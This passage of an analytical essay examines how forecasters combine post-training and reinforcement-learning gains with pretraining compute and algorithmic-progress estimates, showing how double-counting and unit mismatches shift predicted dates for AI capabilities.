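Here *K*max is the exponent's upper limit and *N*₀ is the model size at which the exponent reaches half that limit. At ten times *N*₀ it reaches 91 per cent of the limit. Larger models therefore learned more from each increase in compute, but the advantage levelled off beyond about 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, even though their scores were lower.

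A higher learning efficiency isn't the same as a higher compute-equivalent gain. Suppose the error of models without reinforcement learning also falls as a power law in pretraining compute, with exponent *a*. Multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by *X* is then worth a pretraining multiplier *m*, where

log *m* = *k*(*N*) × log *X* / *a*.

On that assumption, the multiplier grows with model size and levels off once *k* does, so simple addition would work fairly well for large models but not for small ones. This is encouraging for forecasters, but only one Qwen model had more than 32 billion parameters. Addition would also work only for mathematics, because the same training barely improved the models' scores in programming and general science and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

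*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to reinforcement-learning runs, one of which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Larger models improved faster and levelled off at a higher score. When a better base model has this higher ceiling, no amount of reinforcement learning lets the weaker model catch up. A single multiplier therefore can't describe the better model's advantage at every stage of training, as it could if both models reached the same ceiling at different speeds.

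### Varying pretraining and reinforcement learning together

In both of those studies, the models differed in both size and pretraining compute, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by using chess, where pretraining takes little enough compute to repeat many times. They trained small language models to predict the moves in human games, fine-tuned them on examples of exploring several continuations before choosing one, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

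The main analysis covers 36 combinations, with four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters and several amounts of pretraining for each. Pretraining loss predicted the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games improved faster during reinforcement learning. On the harder puzzles, the fits imply that a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens raises the gain from each further order of magnitude of reinforcement learning by about 1.7 percentage points.

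In raw scores, then, pretraining and reinforcement learning strengthen each other's effects, and a formula that added the two effects together would leave out that interaction. Pretraining also raised the highest score that reinforcement learning could reach. For the 20-million-parameter model, Shen and colleagues estimated that unlimited reinforcement learning would lead to a score between 12 and 47 per cent, depending mainly on how good the model was after pretraining.

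The interaction disappeared under other scoring methods. On the easiest puzzles, the best models soon approached a perfect score, so they had little left to gain. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, while more pretraining still helped. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally, although it also made some correct moves more likely that had been very unlikely before. A forecaster would therefore calculate a large multiplier from scores on single attempts, but a multiplier close to 1 from scores on 16 attempts.

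Shen and colleagues do not convert their gains into pretraining compute, but their published curves permit a rough conversion. One curve gives the score before reinforcement learning as a function of pretraining loss, and another gives the score after 10²⁰ operations of it. Reading across from one to the other, reinforcement learning did as much for a model with a loss of 0.60 as lowering its loss to about 0.515 would have done. For a model with a loss of 0.55, it was equivalent to lowering the loss to about 0.468. The two reductions are nearly the same, but they take very different amounts of compute, because the loss on these games cannot fall below about 0.41 and progress slows as a model approaches that floor:

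| Pretraining loss | Loss needed to match reinforcement learning | Equivalent pretraining multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.515 | 11× |
| 0.55 | 0.468 | 36× |
| 0.50 | 0.414 | Meaningless, because it is too close to the floor |

Pretraining compute is about 3.4 times as large in the second row as in the first, and the multiplier is 3.2 times as large. The multiplier therefore rises by nearly 1 OOM for every OOM of pretraining compute, far above the 0.15 at which addition stays roughly accurate. These numbers are uncertain because the curve for scores before reinforcement learning explains only 70 per cent of the variation. But the calculation shows how a gain can be constant in one unit and depend strongly on scale in another. Reinforcement learning was worth about the same reduction in loss each time, and the multiplier grew because the baseline curve was flattening.

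The result could differ for language, because the chess models reasoned entirely in moves and a solution was either right or wrong. To check, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and saved 14 versions of it, after between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. The versions with more pretraining again scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. Extrapolating to larger models was harder. When the researchers left out every run of the 680-million-parameter chess model and predicted its scores from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, about three times the error for the other sizes.

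Training between pretraining and reinforcement learning also affects the results. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning problems to control exactly what a model had seen. With total compute held constant, adding an intermediate training stage before reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar problems by 10.8 per cent over reinforcement learning alone. A multiplier measured without that stage would be too low for a developer who includes it.

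No study yet yields a clean CEG function for reinforcement learning on language models. In the controlled experiments, a better base model usually gains more, until either the model is very large or the test is too easy. But the experiments measure gains in different units, and none measures, at several model sizes, how much extra pretraining a language model without reinforcement learning would need to match one with it. Researchers who study game-playing agents already have a suitable measure. As Zheng and colleagues explain, it rates an agent by the least training compute needed to produce an equally good one. This works for agents that learn entirely through reinforcement learning, because all their training compute is of one kind. A language model uses compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the result depends on how its developer divides compute between them.

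### Counting reinforcement learning twice

When reinforcement learning used about 1 per cent of training compute, leaving it out of the total made little difference. Now that its share has risen, we risk counting it twice, once as training compute because it uses chips and again as a multiplier because it improves performance.

Suppose reinforcement learning multiplies the value of pretraining compute by *m*, so that effective compute is *m* × *C*pre. A forecaster who looks up a model's total training compute will find *C*pre + *C*RL. Multiplying this total by *m* overstates effective compute by a factor of

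(*C*pre + *C*RL) / *C*pre = 1 / (1 − *s*),

where *s* is the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning's share | Overstatement | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01× | Less than 0.01 |
| 9% | 1.1× | 0.04 |
| 28% | 1.4× | 0.14 |
| 50% | 2× | 0.30 |
| 91% | 11× | 1.04 |

The forecaster can avoid the error in two ways. The first is to count only pretraining as raw compute and put the whole effect of reinforcement learning into the multiplier. The second is to count all training compute and compare the new model with one that used the same total for pretraining alone, which reduces the multiplier to *m* × (1 − *s*). A gain of 10× becomes 5× when reinforcement learning uses half of the compute. At a share of 91 per cent it becomes 0.9×, so the developer would have done better to use all the compute for pretraining. In the chess experiments, the reinforcement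 learning behind the 11× and 36× figures used 10²⁰ operations, more than the largest pretraining run in the study, so those multipliers leave out a very large amount of compute.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. As an illustration, it puts GPT-4.5 at roughly $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. It estimates that the new reasoning techniques could achieve the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Pretraining cost would fall 10×, but total cost would fall 9.2×, from $202 million to $22 million, and post-training's share of the total would rise from 1 to 9 per cent.

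OpenAI then spent much more on post-training a smaller model, GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many tasks. A chart of raw training compute would show a decline, so a forecast needs some term for post-training. But Epoch AI also cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 100 per cent in eight months. Total training compute would double without any increase in pretraining, and a forecaster who added that doubling to a full post-training multiplier would count the same post-training twice.

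Companies rarely publish how they divide training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. If a developer starts from equal amounts and increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold, total training compute grows by a factor of 5.5, reinforcement learning's share rises to 91 per cent, and the accounting error exceeds a factor of ten. In the chess experiments, the most efficient share for reinforcement learning was far lower, rising from about 20 per cent for the 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for the 680-million-parameter one. If frontier language models behave similarly, a developer who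 divides compute efficiently would keep the error below a factor of 1.4, but the chess runs are too small to show where the share would level off.

Developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the compute that trained the large model should then count towards the smaller one, and neither method of counting resolves this. If it does count, part of what looks like a gain from a small amount of post-training compute comes from the compute used to pretrain the large model.

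## Statistical estimates across many models

Researchers use the scores of released models to estimate how much leading developers have gained from better methods, because experiments on small models don't measure this. They work out how performance rises with training compute, subtract the improvement that growth in compute explains, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

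Suppose performance rises by *k* for each OOM of compute. Over a year, compute grows by *g* OOMs and the best score rises by Δ*P*. The residual estimate is then

algorithmic progress = (Δ*P* − *k* × *g*) / *k* OOMs a year.

The remainder includes everything that raised the score other than training compute, as well as any errors in the compute figures. It therefore includes post-training only if post-training affects the score.

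### Progress in predicting text

The best-known residual estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. It measures performance by how well models predict text. The researchers started from a scaling law in which loss falls as parameters and training data increase, then allowed both to become more effective each year. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, the two rates of improvement add up to a rate for effective compute.

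They found that algorithmic progress doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, or 2.7× (0.43 OOM) a year. Ten years at that rate gives roughly the 22,000× that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a ten-year gain of between about 110 million× and 340×. Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360× is well within that range.

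The 22,000× estimate covers progress in pretraining and largely leaves out post-training, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

### Progress on benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and a different group of colleagues published in December 2025, uses the benchmark scores of released models. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models reach the top of the scale. To compare models over a longer period, Ho and colleagues gave every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and fitted both to the scores at once:

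score = σ(*α* × (capability − difficulty)).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and *α* is a slope specific to each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The fit doesn't use dates or training compute, which enter only in the next step:

capability = *k* × ln *C* + *b*.

The slope *k* describes the effect of compute, and the intercept *b* describes the quality of the methods. Models of the same generation share algorithms and data, so Ho and colleagues estimated *k* within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated *b* for every model with a known compute figure and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6× a year (0.78 OOM). Across the three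 generations, estimates of this yearly reduction ranged from 1× to 50×, including their confidence intervals.

Much of that 6× comes from post-training. Every model that advanced the frontier after September 2024 was a reasoning model. When a model had several scores on the same benchmark, for example with and without solved examples in the prompt, Ho and colleagues used the highest, so the 6× also includes some gains from prompting. The main gains not fully included are those from custom agent scaffolds, many of which they left out.

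The figure also includes gains from longer answers, which raise the cost of using a model. It may also include some tuning to popular tests. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that AI companies report than on benchmarks they don't. That difference would correspond to about 2× in compute, but it was not statistically significant.

### Adding post-training to each kind of estimate

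Suppose that in one year training compute grows 4.5×, better pretraining methods are worth 3×, and better post-training is worth another 3×. Suppose also that all the conditions for adding multipliers hold. The true total is 0.65 + 0.48 + 0.48 = 1.61 OOMs, or about 40×. Two analysts now estimate it from a residual and add 0.48 OOM for post-training:

| Measure of performance | Residual (OOMs) | Residual plus post-training | Total with compute |
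|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.61 |
| Benchmark scores of released models | 0.95 | 1.43 | 2.08 |

The second analyst gets about 120×, which is three times too high, because the benchmark scores already included post-training. After three years of compounding, the total would be 27 times too high.

The same mistake shows up with the published figures. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Their 6× accounts for 0.30 units. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growth of 4.5× a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate. The close match is partly luck, since the two capability trends come from different selections of models, but it leaves none of the rise to attribute to a separate post-training term. Adding another 3× would predict a rise of 0.73 units a year, above the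 top of the confidence interval.

The first analyst's total is right only because the example assumes the conditions hold. In practice, adding a post-training gain to a residual based on loss combines a measure of text prediction with a measure of task performance. Neither residual is a test of whether models with equal loss benefit equally from post-training.

Subtracting one kind of residual from the other gives only a very uncertain estimate of the contribution of post-training. The central estimates give 0.78 − 0.43 = 0.35 OOM a year, or 2.2×, but the ranges of the two estimates allow anything from 0.16×, which would mean that post-training made models much worse, to 28×. The estimates also cover different periods, since the loss data end in 2023 and the main benchmark analysis starts that year.

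People also disagree about what a residual should include. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, compares each model with later ones that reached the same capability using less compute, and gives a weighted average of 1.76 OOMs a year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called this an overestimate, partly because later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The author asked why that was a problem. It is a problem for someone who plans to add reasoning separately, but not for someone who wants to know how quickly other developers can match an existing model by any method.

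### How the slope affects the answer

Ho and colleagues tried several other methods on nearly the same data:

| Method | Progress a year | In OOMs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope from three Llama generations | 6× | 0.78 | 1× to 50× |
| The same slope, but following the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9× | 0.95 | 3× to 40× |
| One line through all models | 2.7× | 0.43 | 1.1× to 6.5× |
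| Regression on compute and release date together | 20× | 1.30 | 7× to 40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× | 1.00 | 2× to 400× |

Most of the disagreement comes from *k*. A line fitted through all models is too steep because newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms. Using that line means attributing some algorithmic progress to compute. It raises the slope from 0.168 to 0.22 and cuts the estimate of algorithmic progress by more than half.

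Comparing models directly avoids estimating *k*, but the result depends heavily on which models are compared. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues note that naively extrapolating this monthly gain would imply progress of 5¹², or about 240 million×, a year. GPT-5 also relied unusually heavily on post-training, so even a more careful comparison would count a different split between pretraining and post-training as an algorithmic improvement.

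All the estimates that use a line assume that better methods raise *b* and leave *k* unchanged. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues consider what happens if progress changes *k* instead. The same improvements would then add more capability at a large budget than at a small one, which matters for forecasts in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without getting more chips.

A change in slope also makes the residual ambiguous. Take the steep enhancement from the earlier example, which changes the score from 10(*x* − 20) to 12(*x* − 20), where *x* is the logarithm of compute. An old model at *x* = 23 scores 30, and a new one at *x* = 25 scores 60. An analyst who uses the old slope subtracts 20 points for compute and divides the remaining 10 by 10, which gives 1.0 OOM. An analyst who uses the new slope subtracts 24 points and divides the remaining 6 by 12, which gives 0.5 OOM. Both answers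 are correct, because the first is the extra compute needed to match the enhancement at the new model's size, and the second is the compute the enhancement saves at the old model's size.

Ho and colleagues average the slopes from several generations, which gives a value between the two. The oldest Llama generations had slopes of 0.18 and 0.20, but Llama 3.1's slope was only 0.12, which raises the estimated rate of progress to 20× a year. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and were suspicious of the lower slope, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

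Testing whether *k* changes would have required frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute. Estimates of how quickly capability rose among models with similar compute budgets show no steady pattern. Progress ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, and was 1.2 units a year at around 10²⁶·⁶, where there were only three models. The data are therefore compatible with a constant post-training multiplier, but also with one that rises or falls considerably with scale.

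### Selection bias

Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the way companies choose the size of their training runs can distort residuals such as the 22,000×. If companies base that choice partly on the quality of their algorithms, which an analyst can't fully observe, a regression can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of algorithm quality.

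Here is an example with invented numbers. Each OOM of compute actually adds 10 points, better algorithms add 5 points a year, and compute grows by 0.65 OOM a year. Algorithmic progress is therefore 0.5 OOM a year, or 3.2×. Suppose that companies with unusually good algorithms also train larger models, so that among models released at the same time, each extra OOM of compute comes with better algorithms that add another 2 points. The regression then gives a slope of 12 points per OOM, which leaves only 5 − 2 × 0.65 = 3.7 points a year for algorithms. The estimate of algorithmic progress falls to 3.7 / 12 = 0.31 OOM a year, or 2.0×.

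The bias reverses if companies with better algorithms choose smaller runs. With the same numbers, the slope falls to 8, algorithms appear to add 6.3 points a year, and the estimate rises to 6.1×. In both cases, the regression describes the total improvement correctly but divides it wrongly between compute and algorithms, so more data of the same kind would not fix the error.

Post-training can cause the same problem in benchmark data. If a company reserves its best reinforcement learning for its largest models, part of the gain from reinforcement learning will look like a return to pretraining compute. Adding a post-training multiplier to the compute term would then count some of that gain twice, even if the forecaster had left out the residual.

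Ho and colleagues' main estimate compares models within one generation, which largely avoids selection bias because the algorithms are the same. However, the sample is much smaller, with only four models in each generation. The direction of selection bias in the larger sample is hard to determine. Their regression on compute and release date implies a slope of about 0.12, which is below the average for the Llama generations. If better developers tend to train larger models, that would push the slope above the average instead. Errors in the estimates of training compute could explain a low slope, since random errors in the horizontal variable flatten a fitted line.

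### A separate estimate for reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to estimate the gain from reasoning training directly. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They then used the curve to calculate the compute-equivalent gain of a reasoning model, such as o1, over the non-reasoning model OpenAI had probably built it from, such as GPT-4o.

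On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high setting had an estimated gain of about 9×. Across three science and mathematics tests, with Anthropic's Claude models included, the gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of 10×. The pairing of models was partly guesswork. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o.

Ho and Berg warn that the 10× depends on how long the models reason. Turning on extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer, and larger thinking budgets tended to give larger gains. The 10× therefore comes with a much higher cost per answer.

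Another problem is that the 10× may be too low. Later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the curve rises faster than it would from compute alone. At the rates MacAskill and Moorhouse give, each 0.65 OOM of compute comes with 0.48 OOM of better pretraining methods. An OOM of compute along the GPT curve would then equal 1.73 OOMs of effective compute, and a gain of 10× would become about 54×. Ho and Berg mention this risk of underestimation but don't correct for it.

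The gain from reasoning also varied by type of task. About 10 per cent of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement, including one that asks models to work out where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. The collection probably overstates the average gain on real work, because benchmarks usually have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training works best on such tasks.

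Because the benchmark scores already include reasoning models, a forecaster who adds this 10× to the 6× a year counts it twice. The 10× is also a single step, not a yearly rate. Frontier scores on the index that Epoch AI derives from the Rosetta Stone method have risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with about 6 for models without reasoning. Extrapolating the faster trend assumes that post-training will keep producing gains of that size.

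The difference between 14 and 6 doesn't measure the contribution of reasoning training either, because developers moved their best work to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months. It found an acceleration in three measures of capability, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but none in a fourth, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools.

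### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 offer another way to separate the two. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which adds Anthropic's loss curve, that this number does not depend on reinforcement learning. Reasoning before answering does not reduce it either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If two models have the same pretraining loss and one is much more capable, the difference must come mostly from something other than better text prediction.

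GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. The Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

A comparison of two models supports this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On the original Rosetta Stone scale, they scored 1.77 and 2.51. With the average Llama slope, that 0.74 gap is equivalent to about 80× the training compute, and the individual Llama slopes give 40× to 480×. This is far above Ho and Berg's central estimate of 10×, although theirs covers several weaker reasoning models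 and uses a steeper baseline curve. The similar pretraining loss makes it more likely that the whole gap comes from post-training and longer reasoning, but converting the gap into compute remains uncertain.

Ivanov avoids that conversion by reporting a share. He found that capability at a fixed loss rises 52 per cent as fast as the frontier, and the finding held whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. He is unsure whether it applies to leading companies' closed models. A share like this can be used to divide an existing benchmark trend into parts without adding anything to it. But it doesn't show how large either part would have been without the other, because a model with a lower loss may also gain more from reinforcement learning.

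The loss record is less useful for separating the effects of pretraining compute and algorithms. If loss follows a power law and compute grows steadily, loss should fall by a little less each year, so steady compute growth alone can't explain the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in early 2026.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that a backlog could explain the acceleration. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute. The sharp bend would then come from the timing of releases, and extrapolating the steep part would be a mistake. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help test it.

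Even with those compute figures, converting loss into effective compute requires an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach. Suppose loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76 and the part above this floor follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05. The improvement then corresponds to about a 37× increase in effective compute if the floor is zero, and about 9,000× if it is 0.5. Analysts normally fit the exponent and the floor together, but this requires knowing how much compute each model used. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among four weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Another is that the measure doesn't capture advances outside pretraining.

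The measurements may also be unreliable. All the losses were measured on one fairly small body of OpenAI's code, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token even if a model predicts the text equally well. It is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If they don't, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may be larger or smaller than it appears, and the share of progress attributed to post-training may be too high or too low.

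The largest gap is between loss and task performance. Before 2026, capability rose quickly while loss barely moved. Loss then began to fall much faster, but two broad capability indexes showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, how much a lower loss improves capability depends on how much a model writes before answering, and there is no single conversion rate between the two.

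In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing that letter, yet could still be extremely capable. The mismatch between loss and capability is smaller in real models, but a change in training data could improve predictions of boilerplate code without helping a model solve problems, or do the reverse. OpenAI links a loss of about 0.76 to the start of its groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. The loss curve alone doesn't indicate which abilities those will be, or how much post-training a model will need to show them.

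## How the sum changes predicted dates

To predict when models will gain some ability, a forecaster estimates how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute separate today's best models from that ability, then divides by the number of OOMs developers gain each year. Counting post-training in the yearly gain makes the predicted date earlier, while counting it in the distance makes the date later. A forecaster who counts it in only one of the two numbers gets the wrong date, even if every multiplier is right.

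### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of this kind in June 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He compared the four years before GPT-4 with the years after it:

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
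|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Better pretraining algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Base effective compute (the two together) | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | "Major", from base model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent, with no number |

Each of the two trends adds about half an OOM a year, so together they add about 4 OOMs in four years. Reaching the best guess of 5 requires either the larger estimate for compute or a slightly longer period. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly five years before the end of 2027.

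Aschenbrenner's main graph shows only base models. He left out unhobbling because it is "hard to put these on a unified effective compute scale". Only two of the gains he cites are compute multipliers, and they come from different tests. InstructGPT's gain was more than 100× in raters' preferences, and step-by-step prompting gave more than 10× on reasoning problems. The other gains are in test scores and ratings. On a set of agent tasks, systems built on the same GPT-4 base model went from 5 per cent to nearly 40 per cent as post-training, tools and scaffolding improved. Later versions of GPT-4 gained nearly 100 rating points on a chatbot leaderboard.

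He did, however, judge the gains from unhobbling to be at least roughly as large as those from compute or from algorithms. He also estimated a possible future gain from longer reasoning. Models in 2024 could make good use of hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and he asked what would happen if they could use millions. That would be 4 OOMs more test-time compute, his term for inference compute. At the exchange rate that Jones found for the board game Hex, it would be worth about 3 OOMs of pretraining compute, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This estimate was conditional on language models behaving like Hex agents, and he did not add these 3 OOMs to his 5 OOMs.

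### How unhobbling became a third half-OOM a year

Some later readers describe the forecast as three drivers that each add half an OOM a year. The chapter gives no such figure for unhobbling, but readers probably inferred it from the other two. If compute and algorithms each add half an OOM a year and unhobbling is about as large as either, it seems to add another half. The test-time calculation gives a similar result, since 3 OOMs over nearly five years is about 0.6 a year.

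Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, stays closer to the original. He gives half an OOM a year each to compute and algorithms, and lists unhobbling as "discrete" gains on top. Each discrete gain happens only once, so extending the forecast doesn't add to it, as it would with a yearly rate.

Attempts to check the third half-OOM have run into the same problem of units that led Aschenbrenner to leave it out. One attempt counted the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero as a 4.5× gain because the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. But 4.5 is a ratio of scores, not of compute. The improvement would be worth 5.5 OOMs if each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 10 points on that test, and 1.8 OOMs if it added 30. Both figures are well above the 0.65 OOM that a factor of 4.5 represents.

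### From OOMs to years

Suppose an ability requires 6 more OOMs of effective compute, and compute and algorithms together add 1 OOM a year. Without post-training gains, the ability arrives in six years. A one-off post-training gain of 1 OOM leaves 5 OOMs to go, so it arrives in five years. A steady post-training gain of 0.5 OOMs a year raises the rate to 1.5 OOMs a year, so it arrives in four years.

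| Distance to the target | Without post-training | One-off gain of 1 OOM | Steady gain of 0.5 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 3 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 6 OOMs | 6 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| 12 OOMs | 12 years | 11 years | 8 years |

The one-off gain brings the predicted date forward by a year however far away the target is, while the steady gain shortens the wait by a third. For a target 3 OOMs away, both predict a date two years from the start. A forecaster looking back after those two years would see 3 OOMs of progress either way, and could not tell from that total whether post-training would keep contributing.

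The steady gain from unhobbling may not continue. Aschenbrenner himself calls unhobblings "likely finite". If the gain stopped after two years, a target 6 OOMs away would take five years to reach instead of four.

These examples assume that the multipliers add without loss. If developers instead measure each year's post-training gain on a plain model, and half of it disappears when they combine it with earlier gains, the steady term falls to 0.25 OOM a year and arrival takes 4.8 years. The arrival date also changes if a multiplier varies with scale. If the one-off gain is 1 OOM today but grows by 0.2 for each further OOM of effective compute, arrival takes 4.2 years. If it shrinks at the same rate, it reaches zero by the fifth year and arrival takes six years, the same as without the gain.

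An error in the sum can shift the predicted date much more if progress is about to slow. Aschenbrenner argues that we should be uncertain about how many OOMs advanced AI requires, not directly about how many years. He expects developers to gain more than 10 OOMs this decade, and progress to become several times slower after the early 2030s, because spending can't keep growing so fast and specialised chips will have delivered most of their one-time gains. Suppose progress runs at 1 OOM a year for six years and then at 0.25 OOMs a year. A target 8 OOMs away takes 14 years, because the last 2 OOMs take eight years. A one-off post-training gain of 1 OOM reduces that to ten years and a gain of 2 OOMs reduces it to six, so each OOM in the sum shifts the date by four years.

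Epoch AI suggests that scale-dependent changes account for much of the measured efficiency gain. If so, the algorithm term may also depend on the compute term. Suppose growth in compute halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 OOM a year. A target 6 OOMs away then takes eight years to reach if algorithms still add 0.5 OOM a year, but 12 if the algorithm term halves too. A post-training term that depended on scale would slow down in the same way.

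### What the yardstick already contains

The distance to the target is usually less certain, because nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute it would take to match an AI researcher. Forecasters tend to estimate it from a past jump in capability. Aschenbrenner uses the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. If that jump took about 5 OOMs, another 5 should bring another jump of the same size.

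But people formed their impression of GPT-4 by using the finished assistant. Part of the jump came from unhobbling, as Aschenbrenner says. Let *B* be the base effective compute in the past jump and *U* the post-training gain in it, and let *b* and *u* be the yearly rates at which each now grows. The time needed for another jump of the same size is

*T* = (*B* + *U*) / (*b* + *u*).

A forecaster makes the anchoring error by counting future post-training gains (*u*) but leaving out those in the past jump (*U*). Suppose the forecaster puts the target 6 OOMs away because base effective compute grew by 6 OOMs in the past jump. With *b* = 1 and *u* = 0.5 OOMs per year, the forecast is four years. If the past jump also included 2 OOMs of post-training gains, the true distance is 8 OOMs and the answer is 5.3 years. If it included 3 OOMs, the answer is six years, the same as if the forecaster had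 ignored post-training altogether.

More generally, the formula reduces to *T* = *B*/*b* whenever *U*/*B* equals *u*/*b*. If post-training has always been the same share of progress, a forecaster can omit it from both numbers and still get the right date. Post-training makes the predicted date earlier only if its share is larger now than it was in the yardstick.

There is some reason to think it is larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that GPT-4 had 10⁵ to 10⁶ times the effective training compute of GPT-2, or closer to ten million times with post-training included. Taking 5.7 OOMs for the base and 7.0 for the total, and the paper's yearly growth rates, the formula gives three answers:

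| What the forecaster counts | Calculation | Time for another jump |
|---|---|---|
| No post-training | 5.7 / 1.13 | 5.0 years |
| Post-training in both the past and the future | 7.0 / 1.61 | 4.3 years |
| Post-training only in the future | 5.7 / 1.61 | 3.5 years |

Counting post-training gains in both past and future growth moves the predicted date about eight months earlier. Counting them only in future growth moves it another ten months earlier, and those ten months are entirely an error. The calculation depends on Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training multiplies effective compute by 3 each year, which the paper uses for both the past and the future.

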